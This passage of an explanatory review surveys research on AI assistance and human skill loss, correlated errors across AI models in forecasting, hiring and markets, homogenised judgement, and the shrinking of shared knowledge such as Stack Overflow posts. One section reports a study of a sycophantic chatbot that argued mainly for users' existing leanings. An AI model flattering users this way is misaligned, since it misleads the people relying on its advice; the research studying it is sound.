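| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

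The twelve people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, slightly more than the group without AI, and the other twelve averaged about 33%. These averages don't establish that AI does no harm to people who use it to understand, because the participants chose their own way of working. Those who asked about concepts may have been better or more curious programmers to begin with, and some rows describe only two or three people. The random assignment shows that access to this assistant reduced learning on average, but not that a developer from the bottom row would have scored 65% by asking different questions.

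The setting probably made the loss larger than it would be in some workplaces. The researchers told participants to work as fast as they could and paid them a flat fee, which rewards finishing over learning. Participants also took the quiz straight after the tasks, so the experiment cannot show whether the gap would last. Fan cites a 120-person trial by Barcaui that included a surprise test 45 days later. Those who had studied with unrestricted use of a chatbot scored eleven percentage points lower than those who had studied in the traditional way.

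Other experiments have found the opposite. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had students study a topic with or without an AI assistant and then tested all of them without it. Studying without AI raised scores by about one standard deviation, and access to AI added roughly another quarter of a standard deviation. A smaller advantage remained a week later. Excluding students who broke the rules on the first test still left an advantage of 0.15 to 0.27 standard deviations, depending on how the researchers identified them. According to Fan, the gains were concentrated among students who had the assistant explain concepts, while those who had it generate text lost their gains when they no longer had access to it.

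The developers showed the same pattern, and in both experiments the participants chose their own groups. The average results may have been opposite because participants had to finish a job in one experiment and learn in the other. Tutoring experiments also suggest that the effect depends a lot on whether the assistant gives answers or hints.

Some workers also keep what they learn from AI on the job. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied customer-support agents who used an AI that suggested replies during chats. When the system unexpectedly went down, agents who had been using it still handled chats faster than they had before they got it. Their work may have favoured learning because they saw good replies all day and could reuse them, whereas a developer can paste in a finished program without reading it.

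### Giving up sooner

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with a total of 1,222 people. In two of them, participants solved fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. In the third, they answered reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American university entrance test. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar. For the fraction problems, it had already been given the solutions, so participants could get one by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems unaided. The sessions lasted about 13 to 15 minutes, including perhaps ten with AI.

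Participants could skip any problem and wrong answers had no penalty, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign that someone had stopped trying. The table covers the final three problems. The effect size d is the difference in solve rates, measured in standard deviations.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, AI group | Solved, control | d | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
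| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% | 74% | −0.45 | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | −0.20 | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | −0.42 | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment has a serious flaw, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people in the AI group could meet that requirement by copying answers. This removed 43 of 163 people from the control group and only six of 191 from the AI group, so the control group lost far more of its weakest members. In the second experiment, they fixed this by testing everyone before introducing the AI. The difference in solve rates was six percentage points, down from 17 in the first experiment, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

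The second experiment is therefore the better guide for arithmetic. It shows a small drop in performance and, on average, little sign of reduced persistence. The reading experiment better supports the claim that persistence falls, but it is the smallest of the three. It also counted any answer in under five seconds as a skip, on the grounds that nobody could have read the text that quickly.

In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. These participants solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarification. But the 12% who said they had not used the AI solved 89%, well above the control group's 77%. Having an AI available but not using it does not improve anyone's skill with fractions, so these people were probably more able or more motivated from the start, even though the groups did not differ significantly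 on the short pretest. Similar prior differences could explain much of the gap between those who asked for answers and those who asked for hints or clarification.

Adults do not forget how to add fractions in ten minutes, so deskilling does not explain these results. Liu and colleagues propose two other explanations. Instant answers may change people's sense of how long a problem should take, which makes unaided work feel harder than before. People who never struggle through a problem may also not find out that they can. A more mundane possibility is that the control group had just practised on a dozen problems and the AI group had not. That would explain the AI group's lower scores, but it explains less well why people skipped problems.

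All three experiments tested people immediately after they lost access to the AI, so they don't show whether the effect lasts an hour or builds up over months of daily use. The participants also had nothing at stake, and people who skip a fraction problem in a survey may still persist when the result matters to them, as with their own tax return.

### Surveys, brain recordings and field data

Several widely cited studies do not measure unaided ability, or cannot separate the effect of AI from other causes. Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who reported making less mental effort when they used generative AI. Such a survey, like the one Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) conducted with 299 students, can show how people think they work but not what they could do without AI. Less effort may also just mean that the tool is working as intended.

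Kosmyna and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, recorded electrical activity in people's brains as they wrote essays. Zhou reports that those who used ChatGPT showed the least neural engagement. The sample was small, and one would expect less brain activity when a machine does part of the work, as presumably happens when someone does sums with a calculator. Essays written later without help would be better evidence than brain activity of whether the writers became worse at writing.

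*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) measured players' performance on logic puzzles before and after a phase in which some of them could get AI help, at either a high or a low cost. Players' rate of reward rose by 1.95 in the group that never had AI, 1.66 in the high-cost group and 1.32 in the low-cost group. This is the order one would expect if easy help displaces practice, but the difference between the low-cost group and the group without AI passed only a lenient statistical test, so it is only weak evidence.

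Field data cover far more people but leave more room for other explanations. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found that newer cohorts of competitive programmers practise differently, in a way consistent with AI assistance. The study rules out some alternative explanations but does not establish that AI caused the change. Fan also describes records of 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on problems that AI could solve, and they remembered less on supervised tests while their unsupervised scores rose. This pattern is hard to explain unless students used AI for some of the unsupervised work.

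Fan concludes that nobody can yet tell whether AI is eroding skills across a whole population. The experiments that isolate its effect are small, and most of the large datasets don't measure what people can do without AI.

### When the tool is better

A lost skill may not matter if a better tool is always available. Few people with a calculator regret being slow at long division. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), a letter responding to the Polish study, makes this case for medicine. It describes "skill reallocation", in which people practise a task less once a tool reliably does it and turn their attention elsewhere. An endoscopist who no longer has to scan every frame for growths could take more care to expose hidden parts of the bowel wall. According to the letter, this becomes unsafe only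 if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent, degraded or misleading.

A rough calculation favours them. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without, a gain of eight points. Suppose that the entire six-point drop in Poland was real and due to AI. If the system is on for a share q of examinations, the gain outweighs the loss when

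8q > 6(1 − q)

which holds once q exceeds about 43%. A hospital whose system fails only a few days a year would come out far ahead.

Finding more adenomas (precancerous growths) during colonoscopy may not mean better care. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* notes that many of the extra adenomas found with AI are tiny, and that no randomised trial has yet shown that AI reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it. A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues followed endoscopists for three years and found no decline in their unaided detection. But a letter about that study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that examinations without AI found invasive cancer more than twice as often as those with it. The letter suggests that AI may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. The study was observational,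 so hidden differences between patients could also explain the result. But if the letter is right, patients could do worse even when doctors' measured skill doesn't decline.

The tool may also sometimes be unavailable. In the reactions collected by the Science Media Centre, Catherine Menon mentions cyber-attacks and compromised IT systems. The accountants lost their software because the company stopped using it, which can happen even when software is reliable.

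The usual reply to the objection is that people need a skill to check the tool that replaces it. Shen and Tamkin make this argument about code, because developers catch an AI's mistakes by debugging, the skill in which the study's AI group fell furthest behind. Losing a skill also makes checking less worthwhile, because a check is less likely to reveal a mistake. In the example of the tenant's deposit, a check was worth up to £60 if it would catch half of all mistakes, but only £12 if it would catch a tenth. With less reason to check, people get even less practice.

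The strength of this reply depends on the task. A manager who cannot program can still see whether a program produces the right totals, but a doctor who can no longer reach an open-ended diagnosis unaided can hardly check one. Even a system that marks growths on a screen needs some supervision because, as Levartovsky and Kopylov point out in another letter on the Polish study, current devices do not warn doctors who have left part of the bowel wall out of view. The evidence is also incomplete, since Shen and Tamkin measured debugging with a quiz and did not test whether the people who had learned less later accepted more of an AI's mistakes.

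The objection is weaker for novices than for experts. An expert who gives up a skill has some idea of what they are losing, and can probably regain it faster than a beginner could learn it. Novices may also need the skill to learn later ones. Liu and colleagues give the example of fractions, which a calculator can handle but students have to understand before they can learn algebra.

Fan adds that earlier tools took over simpler mental work, so schools could teach the harder work that machines could not do. General-purpose AI can also take over the harder work. In an analysis of 574,740 student conversations with Anthropic's assistant, students most often delegated creating (39.8%) and analysing (30.2%), which earlier tools had left to them.

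## How judgements become alike and errors become shared

A radiologist who misses a cancer may do no harm if a second radiologist reads the same mammogram and finds it. Screening programmes with two readers rely on this, and committees and juries work in a similar way. The safeguard depends on the readers making different mistakes. If both have lost the same skill, or both trust the same AI system, they will tend to miss the same cancers.

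### Why averaging needs different errors

Suppose a hundred people estimate what a house will sell for. Some guess too high and others too low, so most of their errors cancel in the average. But if they have all read the same inflated valuation, they err in the same direction and the average is too high.

The error correlation, r, measures how far judges err on the same cases and in the same direction. It is 0 when one judge's error gives no clue to another's, and 1 when their errors rise and fall in perfect step. If each judge's error has variance σ², the average of N independent judges has an error variance of σ²/N. With an average correlation of r between pairs of judges, the variance is σ²(1 + (N − 1)r)/N, because each judge shares part of their error with the N − 1 others. The group is therefore worth only

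N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

independent judges.

| Number of judges | Worth at r = 0 | Worth at r = 0.2 | Worth at r = 0.77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 1.3 |

The effective number of judges never exceeds 1/r, however many join. Both correlations in the table are realistic. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, measured a correlation of 0.77 between three AI models and cites earlier research reporting 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

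The same result follows from an older identity, which *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) applies to AI forecasts. The squared error of an averaged forecast equals the members' average squared error minus their average squared distance from the averaged forecast. Say two people put the chance of rain at 60% and 80%, and it rains. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. Each is 0.1 away from the averaged forecast of 70%, so that forecast has a squared error of 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.09. If both had said 70%, averaging would not have reduced the error.

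In 2021, Kleinberg and Raghavan applied this kind of worry to AI. They used the term algorithmic monoculture for many decision makers relying on the same or similar models. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy the harvest of a whole region planted with a single crop. According to *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026), they showed that a shared algorithm can leave people worse off overall even when it is more accurate than what each decision maker would have used alone. In hiring, for instance, one firm may hire a strong candidate whom another has misjudged, but not if both use the same ranking.

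AI can harm group judgement in this way only if models make similar errors, people adopt them, and the group's decisions get worse as a result. The evidence is much stronger for the first condition than for the other two.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

People who all use one model obviously receive the same errors. They might hope to avoid this by using models from different companies.

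*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. In one set, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. In the other set, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company chose the same wrong option more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

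Nikhil Garg, who co-wrote that study, also co-wrote the most serious challenge to it. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that researchers must decide how similar independent models would be before they can call models too similar, and that this decision largely determines their results.

Two models can fail together more often than their overall accuracy suggests because some questions are harder for both. Suppose each model answers 80% of questions correctly. If their errors were independent across all questions, both would be wrong on 4% of them (0.2 × 0.2). But suppose both always get the easier half right, and each gets 60% of the harder half right. Even if their errors within the harder half are independent, both are wrong on 16% of that half (0.4 × 0.4), or 8% of all questions, which is twice as many.

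When Jo and colleagues adjusted for question difficulty in the four-option data, the excess similarity shrank sharply and became slightly negative for some pairs. However, they had to infer difficulty from the models' own answers, so their method can't distinguish a blind spot that every model shares from a hard question. They demonstrated this with OpenAI's models, which presumably have much in common. These models showed no excess similarity when analysed alone, but did when the researchers added other companies' models for contrast. Jo and colleagues therefore can't tell how alike the models in the four-option data really are. They found some real similarity in the ten-option data, which covers mostly open models from many developers, because those models cluster by developer and model family rather than by what they are good at.

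This challenge is more about why models fail together than about the consequences. If everyone consults models that fail on the same questions, the errors won't cancel out, whatever the cause. The cause does affect the remedy, because a different adviser is little help with a question that is hard for everyone. But on Kelly and colleagues' benchmark, models tended to do worse on the kinds of question that people found easier, so at least some of the difficulty is specific to models.

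Spiro's figure of 0.77 is the correlation between the forecasting errors of three models that are now old: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Spiro measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. At this correlation, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. The correlation barely changed when Spiro left out questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training.

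This way of measuring error makes any set of forecasters look alike. Two people who sensibly give every coin toss a 50% chance of heads have an error correlation of 1, because both are 0.5 too low when it lands heads and 0.5 too high when it lands tails. A fair comparison would therefore need the correlation between human forecasters on the same 568 questions, which Spiro did not calculate. But the three models did share a real fault, because they all overestimated how likely events were, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

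Aitchison and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 made very similar predictions on 113 Metaculus questions, while Grok 4 differed more from the others. Grok 4 was the third most accurate of the five models tested, but excluding it lowered the score of the best combination of five forecasts by about 1.7 points, on a scale where perfect foresight scores 100. Excluding GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points. Accurate forecasters make similar predictions partly because they are right, so these results don't show that the models make similar errors.

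*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested fifteen models and found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a majority vote of all fifteen was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. A client who followed the majority answer of several chatbots would have done worse than one who used the best chatbot alone, although few clients know which one that is.

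The highest correlation comes from a weaker study. *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) recorded daily recommendations from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US stocks between February and November 2026. When all three models gave a recommendation on the same stock, they all recommended buying more than 95% of the time, and their errors correlated at 0.96. But identical recommendations are right or wrong together by definition, so the correlation adds little to the 95% figure. Over the whole period, 27.5% of DeepSeek's recommendations were to sell, compared with 1.8% of Claude's, so the models were less alike than 0.96 suggests.

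Spiro suggests that better models err more alike because companies train them on much of the same text and then refine them towards similar ideas of a helpful answer. Faulty answer keys could also explain part of the pattern, because when a key is wrong, accurate models will all give the same correct answer and be marked wrong. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested for this. Fifteen small models made rough estimates of quantities, and their errors correlated at about 0.65 after the researchers limited the influence of extreme questions. Removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answers changed the models' average errors by only about 5%.

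### Do people take on the models' errors?

Spiro also looked for signs that AI had influenced human forecasters. On 179 Metaculus questions open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, he compared the crowd's forecasts from before that month with those from February 2023. The crowd had moved slightly towards the AI models' forecasts. That could happen without any influence, because people and models both tend to be closer to the truth once more is known. After Spiro allowed for the eventual outcome, a crowd that started 10 percentage points away from the models moved about a quarter of a point towards them, which could easily be chance (p = 0.36).

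This is poor evidence that people did not absorb the models' errors. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. ChatGPT had been out for barely two months, and the models Spiro used for comparison did not exist yet. Metaculus forecasters also had little reason to defer to AI, since their combined forecasts had about half the squared error of the best of the three models.

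Experiments show more clearly that people move towards AI advice. In the Korean pension experiment by Choi and colleagues, most participants revised their portfolios towards the AI's recommendation, on average by about half the distance. If all of them had seen the same recommendation, their portfolios would have become much more alike.

People can also absorb something useful from an AI. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) gave 991 people an AI assistant for a set of forecasting questions. The control group's assistant was a less advanced model that gave no numerical predictions. People with either of two more advanced assistants made forecasts that were 24% to 28% more accurate than the control group's, even though the researchers had designed one of the two to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events happen.

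### Better individuals, worse groups

Advice can improve every member of a group and still make the group's average worse. If a hundred judges each have a typical error of 1 and their errors correlate at 0.2, the typical error of their average is 0.46. Suppose each judge then moves halfway towards the answer of the same AI, whose typical error is also 1 and whose errors are independent of theirs. Each judge's typical error falls to 0.71, but the typical error of their average rises to 0.55.

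Each person's typical error falls from 1 to 0.71, so each has good reason to be pleased with the AI. But the correlation between their errors rises from 0.2 to 0.6. Averaging the hundred judgements now reduces error only as much as averaging 1.7 independent ones, down from 4.8, and the average's typical error rises to 0.55.

In this example, the group's average also becomes more accurate if the AI's typical error is below about 0.79, roughly a fifth smaller than one person's. Current models probably meet that condition on many questions. On those questions, shared advice makes the group more accurate overall, but when the AI is badly wrong, everyone is wrong in the same direction.

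### Similar stories and similar decisions

The most direct evidence that AI makes people more alike comes from creative work. According to *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), Doshi and Hauser found in 2024 that ChatGPT made individual writers' stories more creative but made the stories less varied as a set. De Rooij and Biskjaer combined 61 such effects from 19 studies in *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (2026). The average effect was small, at d = 0.334 according to their conference paper, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026). At that size, a randomly chosen similarity score from work done with AI would be higher than one from work done without it about 59% of the time. The effect was stronger in tasks that restricted the range of suitable ideas, and some signs suggest that it persists after people stop using AI.

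Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) argue in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* that language models favour common phrasings and views over rare ones because they learn to predict likely text. Users then adopt some of this language, which makes human writing more uniform. The review cites evidence that writing styles have already become less varied on Reddit and in scientific papers. It also suggests, more speculatively, that models may discourage intuitive and associative reasoning because they favour explicit, step-by-step argument.

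None of these results gives a value of r for the formula. A story has no correct version, so when a hundred stories become alike, readers lose variety without gaining accuracy. But when a hundred tenants ask whether their landlord can keep the deposit, their conclusions also become more alike if they all find the right answer. Similar wording is an even poorer guide to r, since two letters to a landlord can share most of their phrases and still demand different sums.

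In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten tasks each from a set of thirty that included investing money, sharing it and updating a probability. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot offered 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it. Even so, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together with the chatbot than without it. In tasks with a correct answer, the chatbot also raised accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations, so people probably became more alike partly because they had learned something.

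Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 specialists, and 82% predicted that the chatbot would instead drive people further apart. When Conlon and Schwardmann made the chatbot more sycophantic, it brought people together less, which makes sense, because an adviser that tells everyone they are right leaves their differences in place.

### When every employer rejects the same person

Hiring shows how shared judgements can change results for a whole population. Suppose ten firms each reject half of all applicants. If they decide independently, an applicant has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being rejected by all ten. If they all use one model with the same criteria, they reject the same half of applicants, and that chance rises to 1 in 2. In both cases the average applicant gets five rejections and each firm rejects half its applicants, so no firm could see the difference in its own records.

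*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) calls this outcome homogenisation, meaning the extent to which the same people get bad outcomes from every decision maker. In tests on standard datasets, sharing training data reliably increased it, but sharing a foundation model (a general model that developers adapt to many tasks) gave mixed results.

Real hiring lies between these extremes. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained records of 3.4 million applicants to 156 employers, all of which used the vendor pymetrics. Applicants play online games that measure traits such as risk-taking, and for each position a model recommends or rejects them based on their play. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected from all ten, more than expected by chance. In a simulation, applicants had to apply to 25 positions to bring the risk of being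 rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

Pymetrics built many different models, but it stored each applicant's game results and reused them for up to 330 days. One poor performance could therefore hurt an applicant's chances with several employers, even if those employers used different models. In the simulation, however, every applicant would have passed at least one model if they had applied for every position.

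For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 applications to 108 large US firms. The firms' decisions closely matched what would be expected if each had decided independently. The comparison with algorithmic screening is imperfect because the researchers wrote the applications, which presumably varied less in quality than real ones. When quality varies more, human recruiters will often reject the same weak candidates even if they decide independently.

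Language models agree even when they come from different companies. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had open models from ten companies choose which of two invented candidates to interview, across 76 occupations. They counted a candidate as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually preferred the rival. This would happen about 1% of the time by chance. The rate was 5.6% for base models, which have only learned to predict text, and 17.3% for the same models after post-training, which turns them into usable assistants.

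Most of the increase came from better judgement. After post-training, the models gave more weight to qualifications, so they agreed more often on who was the stronger candidate. But they also came to share a bias against older applicants. When the researchers gave the same profiles different graduation dates, candidates over 45 were excluded 20.1% of the time, compared with 14.5% for those under 35. The experiment probably overstates exclusion in a real job search, because all ten models compared each candidate with the same rival, while someone who applies to ten firms faces different competitors.

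Kim and colleagues simulated a market in which twenty firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% under independent choices. In a second simulation, 60 applicants competed for jobs at 30 firms that each hired one person. When all firms used the same model, however, successful applicants got jobs they ranked higher, because they had several offers to choose from. Firms did worst when they shared one randomly chosen model, as Kleinberg and Raghavan's theory predicts. They did best when they used each AI company's latest model. These models made more similar errors than a random mix did, but their greater accuracy more than made up for it.

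*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) raises the related objection that people whom every firm excludes have a reasonable complaint only if a workable alternative would reduce exclusion rather than move it to others. If 60 people apply for 30 jobs, half will go without one under any system. This is a good objection to the ten-firm calculation, which counts rejections but leaves out the number of jobs. It is weaker over a career, because independent decisions give unlucky applicants a fresh chance at each search, while a shared model may reject the same people every time.

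### When uniform judgement is desirable

Variety between decision makers also harms some people. Two people with identical benefit claims may get different answers for the arbitrary reason that different officials read them. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) describes a trade-off between this arbitrariness and the risk that one system sets a single outcome for a whole sector. It suggests deliberately keeping some variety where arbitrary individual decisions are the lesser concern.

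Uniform judgement is most desirable where people agree on the standard and can find mistakes later. Tenants with the same contract and the same facts should get the same answer about their deposits, and correcting one widely used system corrects the answer for all of them. The case for uniformity is weaker in hiring, where employers reasonably want different things and rarely learn how a rejected applicant would have performed.

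In financial markets, a sale that protects one investor can cause a crash if everyone makes it at once. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) cites the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading algorithms with similar rules briefly wiped out nearly $1 trillion in market value. In the paper's simulated markets, two capable models from different companies behaved more alike than two weak models from the same company, so switching to a rival's model may give investors little protection.

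## How a community's stock of knowledge can shrink

AI advice can harm a community even when it is correct. A programmer who works out why some software keeps crashing benefits mainly by getting their own program running again, but if they also post the solution on a public forum, others with the same problem can use it. If an AI fixes the crash in a minute, the programmer never works out the cause and has nothing to post.

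### Private effort and common knowledge

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models this worry mathematically. In the model, a good decision requires both general and context-specific knowledge. General knowledge is useful to everyone, such as how a disease works or how bonds differ from shares. Context-specific knowledge concerns one case, such as a particular patient's symptoms or a particular investor's plans. Context-specific knowledge is worthless in the model without general knowledge, since a doctor who sees the symptoms but doesn't understand the disease cannot treat it.

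In each period, the people in a new generation decide how much effort to put into understanding their own cases. That effort also adds a little to general knowledge, but each person's contribution is too small to benefit them, so they ignore it when deciding how hard to work. General knowledge goes out of date as new diseases and financial products appear, so the community has to keep replenishing it.

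In the model, AI advises people about their own cases. More accurate advice reduces what people gain from their own effort, so they make less effort. This is a sensible choice for each of them, but it leaves the next generation with a smaller stock of general knowledge. That generation has even less reason to make an effort, because facts about one's own case are worth less to people who lack the general knowledge to interpret them.

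### The stock in numbers

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, reduce the model to a single line. It is a simplification, which they call "heuristic", and the original's equations are more complicated. If G is the stock of general knowledge on a scale from 0 to 1, next period's stock is

(1 − d)G + k·e

where d is the share lost each period, k the yield of effort and e the average effort. The stock stops changing when the loss, dG, equals the addition, k·e, so it settles at k·e/d.

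With d = k = 0.1, the stock settles at 0.6 when effort is 0.6 and at 0.2 when effort is 0.2. If AI suddenly cuts effort from 0.6 to 0.2, the stock is still 0.56 after one period and 0.52 after two. It takes about seven periods to fall to 0.4, halfway to its new level. People would therefore benefit from the AI long before they noticed the loss of knowledge.

In this example the stock shrinks in proportion to effort. It can collapse only if effort also depends on the stock. Suppose people make an effort of 0.6 while the stock is above 0.4, but only 0.1 once it is lower, because they no longer know enough to benefit from learning more. The stock can then settle at either 0.6 or 0.1, depending on where it starts. If AI lowers the higher level of effort from 0.6 to 0.3, the stock starts falling from 0.6 towards 0.3 and passes 0.4 in the eleventh period. Effort then drops to 0.1, and the stock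 falls towards 0.1. Halving effort therefore leads to the loss of five-sixths of the community's knowledge, and removing the AI at that point would not restore it.

Kallel and El Louadi also describe a second loop, in which the AI's advice gets worse because it draws on the same shrinking stock of knowledge. This is plausible, but the original equations don't include it. In those equations, the AI stays just as accurate, and its advice loses its value because nobody can use it.

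### When the model predicts collapse

Whether knowledge collapses in the original model depends on the elasticity of effort, the percentage by which effort falls when the reward for a little more effort falls by 1%. The critical value is 4, a steep response in which a 10% drop in the reward cuts effort by about a third.

If the elasticity is above 4, a community can end up with either a large stock of general knowledge or none. More accurate AI raises the starting stock a community needs to avoid ending up with none, and beyond a certain accuracy the stock vanishes however large it was at the start. If the elasticity is below 4, any community that starts with some knowledge ends up with the same positive stock, although more accurate AI makes that stock smaller.

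The figure of 4 applies when contributions to general knowledge shrink in proportion to effort. Acemoglu and colleagues also analyze what happens when contributions don't shrink proportionally. For instance, if halving effort still left about 71% of the contributions, the elasticity would have to exceed 8 for collapse to become a trap.

The model's second result is that, under a technical condition, welfare rises with the AI's accuracy up to some point and falls beyond it. Welfare here means what a typical person gains from decisions, minus the effort they put in, once the stock of knowledge has settled. This is because improving already good advice adds little, while each further loss of general knowledge does more harm as the stock shrinks. The accuracy that maximizes welfare is always finite, and for some parameter values it may be zero.

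Better pooling of what people learn, by contrast, raises welfare wherever the community's stock of knowledge can stay above zero. It also lets a community tolerate more accurate AI before its knowledge collapses. But this protection grows slowly with the number of people who share what they learn. In very large communities, that number must be roughly squared to double the AI accuracy the community can tolerate.

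### The decline of Stack Overflow

The best evidence that people contribute less comes from Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers ask and answer questions. Kallel and El Louadi cite a 2024 study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, who found that posting fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release. They measured the drop relative to similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and to mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was then less capable. A general loss of interest in such forums is therefore unlikely to explain the drop.

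Posting has since almost stopped. Users asked 1,336,266 questions in 2022 and 108,981 in 2025, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026), which draws on Stack Overflow's database. They asked 1,442 in July 2026, compared with 207,204 in March 2014, the site's busiest month.

AI can't explain the whole decline in questions, because the number had already fallen by 39% between 2016 and 2022. New users had long complained of hostile moderators, and in a sample of 968 posts by newcomers, 49% met obstacles such as being closed or getting no reply. But the number of questions fell far faster after 2022, by 92% in three years. The later counts have no comparison group, so nobody can say exactly how much of that drop is due to AI.

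Fewer forum questions need not mean an equal loss of knowledge. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* suggests that routine questions may be moving to AI while the forums become smaller and more specialised. If the archive already answered most of them, the community loses little when people stop repeating them. Discussion may also have moved elsewhere. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?* suggests that programmers now ask AI models inside their companies, and Kallel and El Louadi add private chats and internal wikis. If so, people may be reasoning as much as before, but where outsiders can't see it.

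This is a good reason not to treat the count as a measure of effort, but the worry remains. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, people share general knowledge only within separate communities, and the stock also falls when those communities get smaller. A fix recorded in one company's wiki helps only that company. Moving discussion to such places therefore has much the same effect as reducing it, unless AI developers learn from the material and pass it on.

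The Stack Overflow figures cover only contributions, which are one link in the argument. Nobody has shown that programmers as a group now know less, or that they make less effort because their shared stock of knowledge has shrunk. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a similar decline in reading and writing on Wikipedia in areas where ChatGPT is a good substitute, but this evidence also concerns contributions.

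Public knowledge may also shrink where people are paid to produce it. *AI and the Collapse of the www* (Chan, 2026) models publishers who depend on visitors for income. AI systems that answer questions directly keep those visitors away, so information that is expensive to produce can disappear from the web even if every AI answer is accurate.

### How strongly does effort respond?

Kallel and El Louadi's most important objection is that nobody has measured the elasticity on which collapse depends. It probably varies a lot between people. Doctors, lawyers and engineers have licences and reputations to protect and can face legal action for mistakes, so they are unlikely to stop learning even if a machine answers well. People who learn something only to get a task done have less reason to keep learning.

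Acemoglu and colleagues accept part of this, noting that compulsory medical training sets a minimum level of effort, which makes effort less elastic. The MIT Stone Center published their paper, and its summary, *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), likewise predicts that AI will erode knowledge in such professions without eliminating it. Collapse requires such a steep response that gradual erosion seems more likely in most fields.

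Experiments on individual skill loss don't resolve the question, because they didn't vary the reward for effort. Kallel and El Louadi propose comparing teams that receive AI assistants at different times and counting what each team adds to shared code and documentation. They would count people who stop contributing separately from those who only contribute less, because they expect the people who stop to matter more. The study would measure the short-run change in visible contributions, which they acknowledge is not the same as the model's elasticity.

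Contrary to the model's prediction, the common stock of knowledge could also grow if people spend the time they save with AI on harder problems and publish what they find.

### Can AI add to the stock?

In the basic model, only people produce general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi consider this the weakest assumption and add a term to their equation for what AI contributes directly. In the example with effort of 0.2, an AI that added 0.04 each period would bring the stock back to 0.6. AI might also make human effort more productive, for instance by helping a doctor turn a difficult case into a publishable report.

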